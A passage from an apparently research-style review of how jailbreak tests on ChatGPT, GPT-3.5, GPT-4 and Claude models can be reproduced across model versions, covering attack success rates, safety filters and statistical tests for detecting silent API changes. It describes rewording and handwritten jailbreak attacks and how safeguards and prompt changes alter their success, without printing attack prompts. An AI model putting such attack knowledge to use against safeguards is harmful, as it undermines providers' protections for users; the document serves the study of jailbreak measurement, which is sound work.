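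GPT-Live launched with GPT-5.5 in the background, and OpenAI plans to update that model "continuously" as it releases new ones. It has since released the GPT-6 models, so a tester who used GPT-Live in July and again in October may have received answers from two different background models under the same product name. OpenAI announced this policy in advance, so the change would not quite be a silent update, but a general promise of updates doesn't include the dates testers need.

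The user's settings and subscription also affect which model answers. On the Instant setting, GPT-Live uses GPT-5.5 Instant, and on Medium and High it uses GPT-5.5 Thinking with different amounts of reasoning. Paying subscribers get GPT-Live-1 by default, and free users get a smaller version called GPT-Live-1 mini. Two people who test ChatGPT's voice feature on the same day can therefore be testing different systems.

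When OpenAI's system detects possibly unsafe output while GPT-Live is speaking, it can steer the model toward a safer reply, add a safety message or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation. This makes jailbreaks harder to score. If a safeguard cuts the model off after two steps of a forbidden procedure, one judge may count a success because harmful content came out, while another counts a failure because the answer was incomplete. A transcript without timings would not show what happened. A recording would help, but it might not show whether the voice model changed course by itself or a safeguard intervened.

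OpenAI reports that GPT-Live did about as well as Advanced Voice Mode or better in nearly all the safety areas it tested, including self-harm, violence, sexual content and emotional reliance on AI. Because these are the company's own tests and its announcement gives no success rates for jailbreaks, the results are a poor basis for predicting how well VoiceJailbreak or any other published attack would work.

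Full duplex also makes it harder to re-test with fixed inputs. With a turn-based system, a tester can play a recording to the end and wait for the reply. GPT-Live may murmur agreement or interrupt partway through, which changes the conversation before the rest of the recording plays. However, OpenAI claims that GPT-Live is better at waiting through pauses, so it might not cut off the long text jailbreaks that failed in 2024 partly because the app replied too soon. The model or a filter could still refuse them.

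"ChatGPT voice" is now too vague to identify the target of a test. A useful report would include the voice mode, date, subscription plan, reasoning setting, and audio of both sides of the conversation. Even then, it could list only the background model that OpenAI had most recently announced.

Testers can't repeat the VoiceJailbreak experiment on the 2024 system through the older voice modes either. When OpenAI launched GPT-Live, it still gave access to Standard and Advanced Voice Mode where these were available. But in OpenAI's own sample conversation from July 2026, Standard Voice Mode used GPT-5.5 Instant. It still ran a chain of three models, but the language model in the middle had changed.

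## Dated model versions and repeated tests

The FigStep and VoiceJailbreak comparisons are hard to interpret because the teams used different questions, judges and access routes. A cleaner test changes only the model version. Researchers have run such tests with text jailbreaks, mostly on OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. The success rates are out of date, but the studies still show how a version change affects an attack and how easily a tester can misread the change.

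### Old prompts and new prompts on GPT-3.5

In late 2023, developers could call three dated versions of GPT-3.5, from March, June and November of that year. Takemoto (2024), in *All in How You Ask for It*, attacked all three with the same 390 forbidden questions, 30 on each of 13 topics.

Takemoto ran both a fixed-input test and a method re-run. The fixed-input test paired each question with 24 manually written jailbreak prompts that people had shared online. In the re-run, an automated attack reworded each question afresh for each model version, with up to 25 tries. A question counted as a success if any try worked. The November version of GPT-3.5 was the judge throughout.

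| GPT-3.5 version | Handwritten prompts, unchanged | Rewording attack, run afresh |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 (0301) | 77.2% (301 questions) | above 80% |
| June 2023 (0613) | 66.1% (258 questions) | above 80% |
| November 2023 (1106) | 51.3% (200 questions) | 81.0% |

The drop for the handwritten prompts is far too large to be due to chance. It also understates the change, because a prompt counted as successful if it worked even once in 24 tries. If every prompt had the same chance of working, the success rate per attempt fell from about 6% to 3%.

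Takemoto suggests that OpenAI acted against known prompts, perhaps by adding them to a blacklist. A blacklist covering the whole API is unlikely, because it would have blocked the same prompts on the March version too. The change more likely came with each new version, through its training or a filter that applied only to that version. (This assumes that Takemoto tested the three versions at about the same time, which the paper doesn't state.)

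However, a change outside the model can have a similar effect to a new version. In another experiment, Takemoto added a reminder to behave responsibly to the system prompt and the user's message. On the November version, this lowered the success rate of the handwritten prompts from 51.3% to 35.9%, about as much as the change from the June version to the November version did. The rewording attack's success rate fell only from 81.0% to 75.4%. A provider could therefore make a paper's published prompts fail by rewording its system prompt, while leaving the weakness almost unchanged.

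By November, many of the handwritten prompts' remaining successes were mild. Of the 200 questions on which they still worked, 117 asked for legal, financial or health advice or for help with political lobbying, and plain questions on these topics often worked too. The handwritten prompts succeeded on 10% of the questions about illegal activity, and the rewording attack succeeded on 60%.

The model may have improved somewhat even though the rewording attack's success rate stayed above 80%. Takemoto acknowledges that repeated rewording can change a question's meaning, and every version of the model would answer a sufficiently mild question. The paper is also unclear about whether the judge compared each response with the original question or the reworded one.

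When Takemoto used Gemini Pro instead of GPT-3.5 as the helper model that reworded the questions, the success rate on GPT-3.5 fell from 81.0% to 65.1%. A later team that had to replace a retired helper model might see a similar drop even if the target model had not changed.

### Tests every two weeks

Chu and colleagues, who later published their comparison of 17 attacks as *JailbreakRadar*, also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks, using the attacks that don't need access to a model's weights. They accessed both models by alias.

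On February 16, 2024, OpenAI moved the GPT-3.5 alias from the June 2023 version to one from January 2024. All but one of the attacks became less effective. Handwritten templates lost most of their effectiveness, as did most of the attacks that disguise a request, for example by encoding it. Three automated attacks that search for new prompts (GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP) declined much less. This is close to Takemoto's result, although Chu and colleagues don't say whether they generated new prompts for these attacks in each round.

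In the paper's main results, one popular handwritten template has a 99% success rate on "gpt-3.5-turbo". That rate was almost certainly measured on the June 2023 version, because the handwritten templates worked much less well after February 16. Anyone who tried the template under the same model name in March 2024 would have reached a different model and probably had much less success.

The success rates kept fluctuating slightly after the alias moved to the January version. GPT-4's alias didn't move, but two attacks on it became slightly less effective. Chu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI was still making minor updates, but chance is at least as good an explanation. If a true success rate is 50% and every response is an independent draw, two rounds of 160 questions will differ by six points or more nearly 30% of the time. The paper's figures for GPT-4 have spreads of 2 to 11 points, depending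 on the attack.

The team could have checked for updates by testing one of the study's five open-weight models on the same schedule. If that model's results had fluctuated as much as OpenAI's, even though its weights were fixed, the fluctuation would not have been a reason to suspect OpenAI of changing anything.

### Newer versions are not always harder to jailbreak

Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with Chu and colleagues', cover more versions in *Robustness Over Time*. They call a significant version change an upgrade and a smaller change within a version an update. By their definition, the release of the January 2024 GPT-3.5 was an upgrade, while OpenAI continuously updates the model behind the alias "gpt-3.5-turbo".

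For the jailbreak tests, they used the question set from Chu and colleagues and the three automated attacks named above. They ran each test three times and had GPT-4 judge the responses. They don't say which version of GPT-4 they used as the judge, although GPT-4 was one of the models whose versions they were comparing. The main text ranks the versions mostly without giving rates.

| Model | Versions compared | Most resistant to the attacks | Least resistant |
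|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | June 2023, November 2023, January 2024 | November 2023 | The other two were both weaker |
| GPT-4 | June 2023, November 2023, January 2024, April 2024 | January 2024 | April 2024 against GPTFuzz, June 2023 against PAIR and TAP |
| GPT-4o | Three versions, the latest from November 2024 | November 2024 | Not ranked in the main text |

The newest GPT-3.5 was easier to jailbreak than the version before it, and the newest GPT-4 was the weakest GPT-4 version against one attack, while GPT-4o became more resistant. Because the GPT-3.5 alias switched directly from the June 2023 version to the January 2024 version, developers who relied on it never received the most resistant one.

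The paper concludes that newer versions are no more robust than their predecessors in any of the model families. Its jailbreak results don't fully support this, because the latest GPT-4o and the newer versions of a small Qwen model from Alibaba resisted attacks better than earlier versions did. The conclusion also draws on two other kinds of test, which measured whether altered text led models to misclassify sentences and whether models could tell a correct answer from a made-up one. The abstract's claim that updates don't consistently improve robustness is fairer.

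One of the paper's measures can also make a weaker version look better. The performance drop rate is

PDR = (refusal rate without an attack − refusal rate under attack) / refusal rate without an attack.

Suppose one version refuses 50% of plain questions and 40% of attacks, while another refuses 90% and 63%. The second is safer in both conditions, but its PDR is 30%, compared with 20% for the first. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and use it to explain some of GPT-4's low drop rates.

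The two teams also tested models that should have been identical. For the June 2023 GPT-4, Chu and colleagues found that 38% of plain questions got a forbidden answer, while Liu and colleagues report a refusal rate of 53.7%, which implies that about 46% got an answer. That gap is about the size of the spread in the earlier result. The gap for Llama 2 is much larger. Chu and colleagues got forbidden answers to 31% of plain questions from the smallest chat model, but Liu and colleagues report refusal rates near 100% for every Llama version of that size. Meta published the weights, so they can't have changed. Some other difference between the two set-ups apparently moved the result by about 30 points, more than the whole decline Takemoto measured between versions.

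Liu and colleagues also ran weekly tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from the fourth week of 2024. They didn't have time to repeat every attack each week, so these tests measured only misclassification, not jailbreaks. The results for GPT-3.5 changed sharply between February 12 and 19 (the paper gives the year as 2023, evidently by mistake), when the alias moved. Accuracy fell on three of the five tasks and rose on another. After that they saw only small fluctuations, which they again tentatively attribute to minor updates. GPT-4 hardly changed. The only clear change in the weekly tests therefore came from the alias moving from one dated version to another, and the team would not have seen it if they had requested the June version by its full name.

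They offer a possible reason why the November 2023 GPT-3.5 was the best of its family at resisting jailbreaks but the worst at classification. OpenAI's announcement from that month mentions new systems for keeping "GPTs" within its usage policies, and they suggest that these systems also hurt performance on other tasks. But "GPTs" there means the custom chatbots that users build in ChatGPT, so the announcement is poor evidence about a model in the API. Their own experiment is more useful. They trained an open-weight Qwen model on about 20,000 safety examples, which made it better at resisting all three attacks but worse on three classification tasks. Safety training could therefore have caused the same pattern in GPT-3.5, though nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it.

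### Few repeated tests with images or audio

Published studies that run the same image or voice jailbreaks on successive versions of a model appear to be very rare. The AHELM benchmark comes closest. It sent the same spoken prompts to two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the newer one refused far less often. But the team tested both versions in the same few months and did not repeat the test later.

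One-off tests are more typical. *Beyond Text* (2025) measured image jailbreaks on GPT-4o and three open-weight models, and audio jailbreaks on gpt-4o-audio-preview and two Gemini 2.5 models. The paper lists exact model versions in an appendix, which in principle makes the tests easier to repeat. However, OpenAI shut down gpt-4o-audio-preview about seven months after the paper appeared, and plans to shut down GPT-4.1, the judge model, on January 14, 2027.

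The text results are only a rough guide to how repeated image or voice tests would turn out. Providers can train against a published attack image, as they can against a handwritten prompt, so it would probably become less effective sooner than a procedure for making new images. But a version change can also alter how a model processes images or speech, a factor absent from the text studies.

### Names without dates

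A tester who wants to repeat an experiment needs to know whether the model name refers to one fixed version, which depends on the provider and the year. According to Anthropic's *all models* page in 2025, dated versions were identical on every platform and didn't change, while names ending in "latest" moved automatically to the newest version. Anthropic's newer, undated names also refer to fixed versions.

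OpenAI still offers dated identifiers for many models. Its *GPT-6 Astra* page recommends snapshots to keep "performance and behavior" consistent, but the only snapshot it lists, gpt-6-astra, has no date. OpenAI's undated names have often been aliases, so a careful tester would save a copy of the provider's documentation with the results.

It can be hard to find out later which model version an alias pointed to. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked when "gpt-4o" had started to refer to its August 2024 version. The reply listed the version each alias pointed to when it was posted, but not the dates of the changes. Testers can avoid this problem by saving the full API response, which has included the specific version that answered.

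Even recent work on model versions can leave out their dates. *Evolving Security in LLMs* (Wei, Shang and Bai, 2026) investigated whether newer models are safer, with 500 samples for each of four attacks, but it lists its two closed models as "gpt3.5-turbo" and "gpt4-turbo", without dates.

Apps give testers less information about which model version they are using. OpenAI can change a ChatGPT model without changing its name, as it did on May 28, 2026, when it updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API. OpenAI updated chat-latest, the nearest API equivalent to the ChatGPT model, again on November 24, and says it will update the underlying snapshot regularly. Some app features, such as GPT-Live with its background model, depend on several changing models at once. In all these cases, the test date is the best available identifier, but it doesn't let anyone run the same version again.

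### How long a version lasts

Providers retire dated versions quickly. The table gives some examples, with lifetimes measured from the date in the version's name to the announced end of access through the provider's own API.

| Dated identifier | Notice given | End of access | Approximate lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 29 months |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months |
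| gpt-realtime-mini-2025-12-15 (voice) | July 20, 2026 | January 20, 2027 | 13 months |
| claude-3-opus-20240229 | June 30, 2025 | January 5, 2026 | 22 months |
| claude-opus-4-1-20250805 | June 5, 2026 | August 5, 2026 | 12 months |
| claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | September 30, 2026 | November 30, 2026 | 14 months |

Academic publishing takes up much of the time a model is available. Liu and colleagues submitted their article in April 2025, and the journal published it almost eleven months later. If a model comes out on the day a team submits a paper about it and stays available for 12 to 16 months, readers may have only one to five months to repeat the experiment after a similar delay.

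On its *Model deprecations* page, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. OpenAI usually gives six months' notice, or three for specialized variants such as chat versions, and may move faster if safety or compliance concerns require it. It also gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although they look like generally available models, and does not explain the shorter notice on its page.

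The December 2024 version of GPT-4o Audio that AHELM used is already gone, since OpenAI scheduled its shutdown for July 23, 2026. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which wrote the answers in AHELM's cascades, stays available until January 14, 2027. Until then, a team could run the same recordings through a cascade built on it to check whether the very high refusal rates persist.

A company can also remove a model from its app long before removing it from the API. According to *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (2026), a blog summary of the company's announcement, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu on February 13, 2026, when it accounted for 0.1% of daily traffic. Developers could still call it through the API, so anyone who wants to repeat an old ChatGPT experiment on GPT-4o must do it there.

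### The case for dated identifiers

A dated identifier lets a later team test the old and new versions side by side, on the same day and with the same judge. This makes it much easier to explain why a successful attack reported on the old version could not be reproduced.

| Old version today | New version today | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Attack works | Attack fails | The provider changed the model, or the new version has its own filter |
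| Attack fails | Attack fails | Something other than the version differs, such as a shared filter, the judge or the attack inputs |
| Attack works | Attack works | The weakness remains, and any team that failed to find it probably ran a different test |
| Attack fails | Attack works | The new version is easier to attack, and something else has changed since the original test |

A test on the new version alone can't separate the first two cases. The comparison still needs enough tries to rule out chance.

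Testing the current app as well as a dated version addresses the objection that most people don't use dated versions, so a result for an old snapshot may not apply to any assistant the public can reach. The dated version is still worth testing because it gives later researchers something to compare with, whereas a result from the app describes only what users could do on one day.

A more serious limit of dated versions is that the safety filters can change while the model name stays the same. Anthropic tells customers that if a stable model starts to behave differently, the most likely cause is an update to the surrounding infrastructure, which includes the safety classifiers. It expects such differences to be minor, but a minor change in a classifier can stop a jailbreak.

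Testers of Claude models, like those of GPT-6 Astra, may be unable to reuse an old temperature setting. Anthropic removed the setting from the API version dated October 21, 2026, and earlier API versions reject non-default values for its newer models.

Outsiders also have difficulty verifying that the weights are fixed. In the forum thread *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies about "snapshots"*, one post described two dated GPT-3.5 versions as subject to continued changes. A reply said that the API models were "intended to be static snapshots" and that any change would be a bug. Customers can't inspect the weights to settle such a dispute, so outside checks have to rely on the model's outputs.

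### Access after retirement

Once a provider retires a version, the comparison above is possible only if some form of access remains. OpenAI says that in some cases developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, and refers them to its sales team. This could keep an old model available for research, but it has no published price and no guarantee, and few academic teams could plan a reproduction around it.

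Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again, but it gives no date. It lists the loss of access for researchers doing comparative studies as a downside of retiring models. It doesn't currently offer researchers in general a way to call a retired model. Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud service set their own retirement dates for Claude models, so a version may remain there after Anthropic's API drops it. A tester who uses one of these services should have the same weights but may face different filters.

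The providers' stated reasons for retiring models are mostly practical. Anthropic says it needs the capacity for new releases. *Deprecation notice*, a forum copy of an email from OpenAI, lists improving reliability and simplifying the choice of models as the company's aims. These are good reasons not to keep every old model available to all customers at full speed, but weaker reasons not to keep a small archive for researchers, which could run requests in batches, load an old model only on certain days and have long waits.

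Safety is a better argument for restricting access. Both companies say that newer models are safer, and an archive would preserve older versions with publicly known jailbreaks. This risk would be much smaller if the provider vetted researchers and logged their requests. The provider would also have to let them run known attacks without suspending their accounts, since the research requires sending forbidden requests.

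Reproducing an image or voice jailbreak would require the original system prompt, the filters and the software that resized pictures or processed sound, as well as the model weights. Keeping all of this running would cost more than storing the weights alone, and a provider might not want to expose old filters to people looking for ways around them. The provider could more cheaply re-run submitted attack files on the complete old system and return only the scores, but researchers would have to trust it to run the test and score the responses correctly.

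## Statistical tests for unannounced API changes

Neither Chu et al. nor Liu et al. could tell whether the small fluctuations they saw in OpenAI's models came from minor updates or chance. Other researchers have since developed tests for this problem. A tester sends the same harmless text to an API on two dates and calculates how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise if nothing had changed. The tests respond to new weights, a reworded system prompt or different hardware, but they don't show which of these changed.

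### Comparing two samples of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the API in question and from a reference, such as the same API at an earlier date or a downloaded copy of an open-weight model. The null hypothesis is that each possible answer to a prompt has the same probability from both sources.

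The distance between the two samples is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It depends on a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two answers are:

MMD = (average k within sample 1) + (average k within sample 2) − 2 × (average k between the samples).

If both samples come from the same distribution, answers from different samples are about as similar as answers from the same sample, so the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is close to zero.

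Suppose a tester sends an API a photo of a sofa ten times in March and asks it to name the object in one word. The model answers "sofa" nine times and "couch" once. In June, the same test gives "sofa" three times and "couch" seven times. The kernel equals 1 if two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. Among the 45 pairs of March answers, 36 match (0.80). Among the 45 June pairs, 24 match (0.53). Between March and June, 34 of 100 pairs match (0.34). The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is therefore 0.80 + 0.53 − 2 × 0.34 ≈ 0.65.

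A permutation test shows whether an MMD of 0.65 is large. The tester pools the 20 answers and recalculates the MMD for every way of splitting them into two groups of ten. Of the 184,756 splits, 3,652 give an MMD at least as large as the original. The p-value is 3,652 / 184,756, or about 2%, so a difference this large would be unusual if the system had not changed.

Long answers are rarely identical, so Gao and colleagues use a kernel that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. They tested it on open-weight models they had altered, for example by storing the weights at lower precision (quantization) or adding a watermark to the output. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected an alteration about three times in four. It was much less likely to detect a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

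In the summer of 2024, the team tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one provider) serving four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, some by as much as a different company's model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, a provider whose endpoints passed every test.

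These audits compared providers' endpoints with the published weights at a single point in time, so they don't show how often an endpoint changes. But they matter for jailbreak studies that use an open-weight model as a control, because researchers who access that model through a hosting company may not be testing the model its developer released.

### Tracking the probability of one token

Audits are cheap to run once but expensive to run continuously. At GPT-4.1 prices, collecting one answer to each of the 25 prompts every hour would cost about $146 a year per endpoint. A project that ran ordinary benchmarks on five models four times a day ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) reduced the cost of hourly sampling to $0.14 a year.

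A log probability is the natural logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a token. A 50% probability gives −0.69, and a 1% probability gives −4.6. Some APIs return these values for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each position. They carry more information than the answer itself, which shows only the token that the service sampled.

The method sends the single letter "x", requests one token of output and records the log probabilities. After many requests, the tester averages the values for each token before and after a given time and calculates

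S = average over all tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|.

If three tokens had mean log probabilities of −0.2, −2.0 and −4.0 before and −0.3, −1.8 and −4.6 after, S, the average absolute difference, would be (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.3. A permutation test then gives the p-value. The tester can't just check whether the means are equal, because log probabilities vary slightly from request to request even when the model stays the same.

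To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models, ranging from barely changed to badly damaged. They report each method's area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the method scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly sampling per year |
|---|---|---|
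| Log probability of one token | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

Using log probabilities is far cheaper, but its accuracy advantage over algebra questions is less certain because the intervals overlap. Log probabilities did best on very small changes, including a single step of fine-tuning. The main drawback is access, since only 164 (23%) of 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned log probabilities.

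### 189 endpoints, 37 suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues also ran their method hourly on 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Tracking time totaled 42.8 years, an average of less than three months per endpoint, so many endpoints were tracked for only part of the study.

The team reported a change only when S, calculated from two adjacent 24-hour windows, was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The rule had to be strict because testing every hour for 42.8 years means about 375,000 tests, and a 5% error rate would produce nearly 19,000 false alarms even if no provider changed anything. But an S of 1.0 means that token probabilities moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so the field study would have missed most of the subtle changes that the method can detect in the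 laboratory. Its count of 37 changes is probably too low.

No provider confirmed any of the changes. In June and July 2025, the team wrote to some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 changes looks trivial, because the tokens on that endpoint changed while their probabilities stayed the same. This suggests a small change to how the software converts tokens to text.

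Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which makes the study harder to use as evidence about ChatGPT or Claude. Published weights don't change by themselves, so the hosting companies probably caused these changes, perhaps by altering their software, hardware or numerical precision, or by switching to different weights. Chauvin and colleagues conclude that undisclosed changes are pervasive whether or not a model is open. Their counts by provider support this for hosting companies but not for developers of closed models.

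| Provider | Endpoints | Combined tracking time (years) | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Seven companies that mainly serve open-weight models | 152 | 31.5 | 34 |

At most 37 of the endpoints served closed models, since only OpenAI, xAI and Azure were likely to offer any. Those 37 had three changes in 11.3 years of combined tracking, or about 0.27 per endpoint per year, compared with 1.08 for the rest. At the lower rate, about one closed endpoint in four would change noticeably in the year that often passes between a jailbreak paper and a re-test. But with only three changes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.8 per year.

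The study found no changes in OpenAI's endpoints, which is the result most relevant to the earlier suspicions about minor updates. It should have found about seven if those endpoints had changed as often as the open-weight ones. This is good evidence that OpenAI's API models were more stable than hosted open-weight models in late 2025, but it is little evidence about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2024, when Chu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues ran their tests. The study also included no endpoints from Anthropic or Google.

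A model's stability may also depend on which provider serves it. Azure's endpoint for GPT-4o changed once between June and December 2025, while OpenAI's August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o showed no change in the same months. The two may have been different versions, but a team that tested jailbreaks through Azure shouldn't assume that its target was as stable as OpenAI's.

### Inputs on which the model is nearly undecided

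Most closed models don't return log probabilities, so a tester has to rely on the answers alone. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) introduces a cheaper way to do this called B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking). A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the answer.

At temperature zero, a model normally picks its most likely token every time. A small change to the model rarely alters that choice, so most prompts can't detect it. On a border input, where the top tokens are almost tied, tiny variations in the computation can change which one is picked, so repeated requests give different answers. If the model changes even slightly, one token usually becomes clearly the most likely and the answers become uniform. The paper proves a version of this for very small changes. As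 the temperature approaches zero, the ratio of signal to sampling noise goes to zero for ordinary inputs and, for nearly every kind of change, to infinity for exact ties.

The procedure has two stages:

1. The tester sends thousands of very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps five that gave more than one answer. The tester then sends each of these 50 times to record how often each answer occurs.
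2. At each later check, the tester sends each of the five prompts three times and compares the answers with the record.

Three answers to a single prompt are weak evidence of a change. If two tokens are exactly tied, an unchanged model will give the same token three times in a row 25% of the time, which looks like a change. With five prompts, this would happen on all of them by chance only about 0.1% of the time. The team therefore averages the differences across prompts, and in its field test it also required a shift to last at least four days.

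The team tested B3IT on altered versions of nine open-weight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. With hourly monitoring, it reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. At that price, the best rival method that uses only answers, a temperature-zero version of Model Equality Testing, reached 0.61. Raising that method's AUC to 0.88 cost $67 a year, hence the claim that B3IT costs one-thirtieth as much. The comparison is reasonable, since the team also tried many settings for the rival methods. But the models were small, and the team ran them itself with simulated traffic from other users, so the ratio may differ for a large commercial model.

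In a field test, the team found border inputs on 53 of 93 endpoints and checked those endpoints daily for 23 days, during which eight changed. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, a blog post about both methods, Chauvin acknowledges that this change was not secret. A user who kept calling the old name and didn't read the notice would still have received answers from another model.

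The search found border inputs for GPT-4o and for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the method can work on closed models. It found none for Gemini 3 Flash or for Claude Sonnet 4.5 accessed through Amazon Bedrock. The three changes the paper discusses by name were all on open-weight models, so B3IT adds little to the estimate for closed models.

B3IT needs a temperature at or near zero, because at ordinary temperatures many prompts give varied answers and the sharp signal disappears. OpenAI and Anthropic no longer let users set the temperature to zero on several newer closed models. B3IT also works poorly on models that reason before answering and hide the reasoning, because the first token the tester sees is not the first one the model produced. It failed on two of OpenAI's open-weight models on Amazon Bedrock for this reason. In either case, a tester may have to return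 to comparing larger samples of answers at the default temperature, as Gao and colleagues did.

### Changes that these tests miss

All three methods need an API, so they can't monitor a product that exists only as an app. The system prompt of the Grok assistant on the social network X changed three times in 2025, and xAI attributed two of the changes to rogue employees and one to a faulty update. A test of xAI's API might not have detected them. ChatGPT's voice feature has the same problem, and playing hundreds of recordings to a phone every few hours is impractical.

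A safety filter that blocks only harmful requests will let the letter "x" through before and after an update, so the provider could make a classifier much stricter, and stop a published jailbreak completely, without affecting any of these tests. Anthropic's promise of fixed weights would still allow this kind of change. If a monitor detects no change, that is evidence that the model is the same, but almost no evidence about the filters around it.

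Text prompts also bypass the parts of the system that handle images and sound. When OpenAI fixed GPT-5.4's image encoder in March 2026, a monitor that sent only text would probably have detected no change. The B3IT team tested models that accept images or speech, such as Mistral's Pixtral and Voxtral, but probed them with text.

A detected change may also be unrelated to safety. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail in December 2025. Parasail confirmed that it had moved the model to a different hardware provider after a machine failed. A jailbreak might work just as well after such a move.

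### Sending harmless pictures and clips with an attack

A jailbreak team could cover some of these gaps by sending a fixed set of harmless pictures or audio clips on the same day as its attack, through the same route and with the same settings, and publishing the exact files and every answer. A later team could resend the files and use a two-sample test to check whether the system still handled ordinary pictures or speech the same way.

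The harmless files should resemble the attack files. For FigStep, they could include pictures of harmless sentences in the same font, size and file format. For VoiceJailbreak, they could include ordinary questions in the same synthetic voice, about as long as the attack recordings. Each file should come with a question that has a short answer. A pilot run could then identify the questions on which the model's answers vary, as in the sofa example. These are the most useful, for the same reason that border inputs are.

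The team should also send some questions as plain text. If the answers to pictures shift but the answers to text don't, the image processing has probably changed. If both shift, the cause is more likely to be the model, the system prompt or the hardware.

If a model gives a particular answer to a question 50% of the time, a tester needs about 90 answers on each date to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%. Combining 20 pictures in a single test reduces the number of answers needed for each picture. Sending each of the 20 pictures ten times would take 200 requests, a small addition to most jailbreak studies.

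If the attack fails on the later date but the answers to harmless prompts haven't changed, a new model is less likely, and the most likely causes are a stricter filter, a different judge or badly rebuilt attack files. Gao and colleagues found that training a Llama model on computer code noticeably changed how it continued Wikipedia articles, which suggests that retraining usually leaves traces on unrelated inputs. But safety training can't be ruled out completely, because Chauvin and colleagues found that all the methods they tested struggled to detect LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to a model.

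If the harmless answers have changed, the later team knows it is testing a somewhat different system, but not whether the change caused the attack to fail.

The monitor that Leshin and colleagues built is the closest precedent. It sends the same text prompts to every endpoint every few hours, using 800 short requests each time, and compares the first token of each answer with earlier results. In trials on self-hosted models, it detected a new model family, a new version, new serving software and lower precision at the next check, with no false alarms. It took 18 checks to detect a change in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Unlike with B3IT, the team doesn't have to search for new prompts after a change.

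None of these monitoring projects sent pictures or sound. Gao and colleagues list other kinds of data as future work, although the statistics carry over easily. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to a model's choice of tools rather than its text. It is unclear whether any jailbreak team has published a harmless set of pictures or clips for this purpose. It is too late to collect one for the original tests of GPT-4V and ChatGPT's 2024 voice mode, because those systems no longer run.

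## Controlled experiments on randomness

Repeating a jailbreak test can give a different result even when the provider has changed nothing. The model picks its words partly at random, many attacks generate their inputs at random, and a judge may score the same response differently across runs. Researchers can measure these effects most reliably on open-weight models.

Most of the model's randomness comes from sampling. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a score z, and the service picks a token with probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose a reply can begin with only two tokens, one that opens a refusal and one that opens an answer, and the refusal token's score is higher by 2. The model then starts to answer about 12% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 2% of the time at 0.5, and almost never near zero.

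### Differences at temperature zero

Identical requests often get different replies even at a temperature of zero, where the replies should be identical. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent each of 20 harmless prompts ten times to each of two Anthropic models. The replies matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The differences begin with rounding. A computer stores each number to a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the software that runs a language model normally adds numbers in a fixed order for a given size of input. The paper disputes the common explanation that graphics chips combine the results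 of parallel additions in whatever order they finish. The order changes with the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, and according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), requests can join and leave a batch while the model is still writing its replies.

*LLM-42* (2026) describes how these tiny differences build up across the model's layers and from token to token until they change the reply. The reply changes where two tokens are almost equally likely, as on the border inputs that Chauvin and colleagues used to detect updates.

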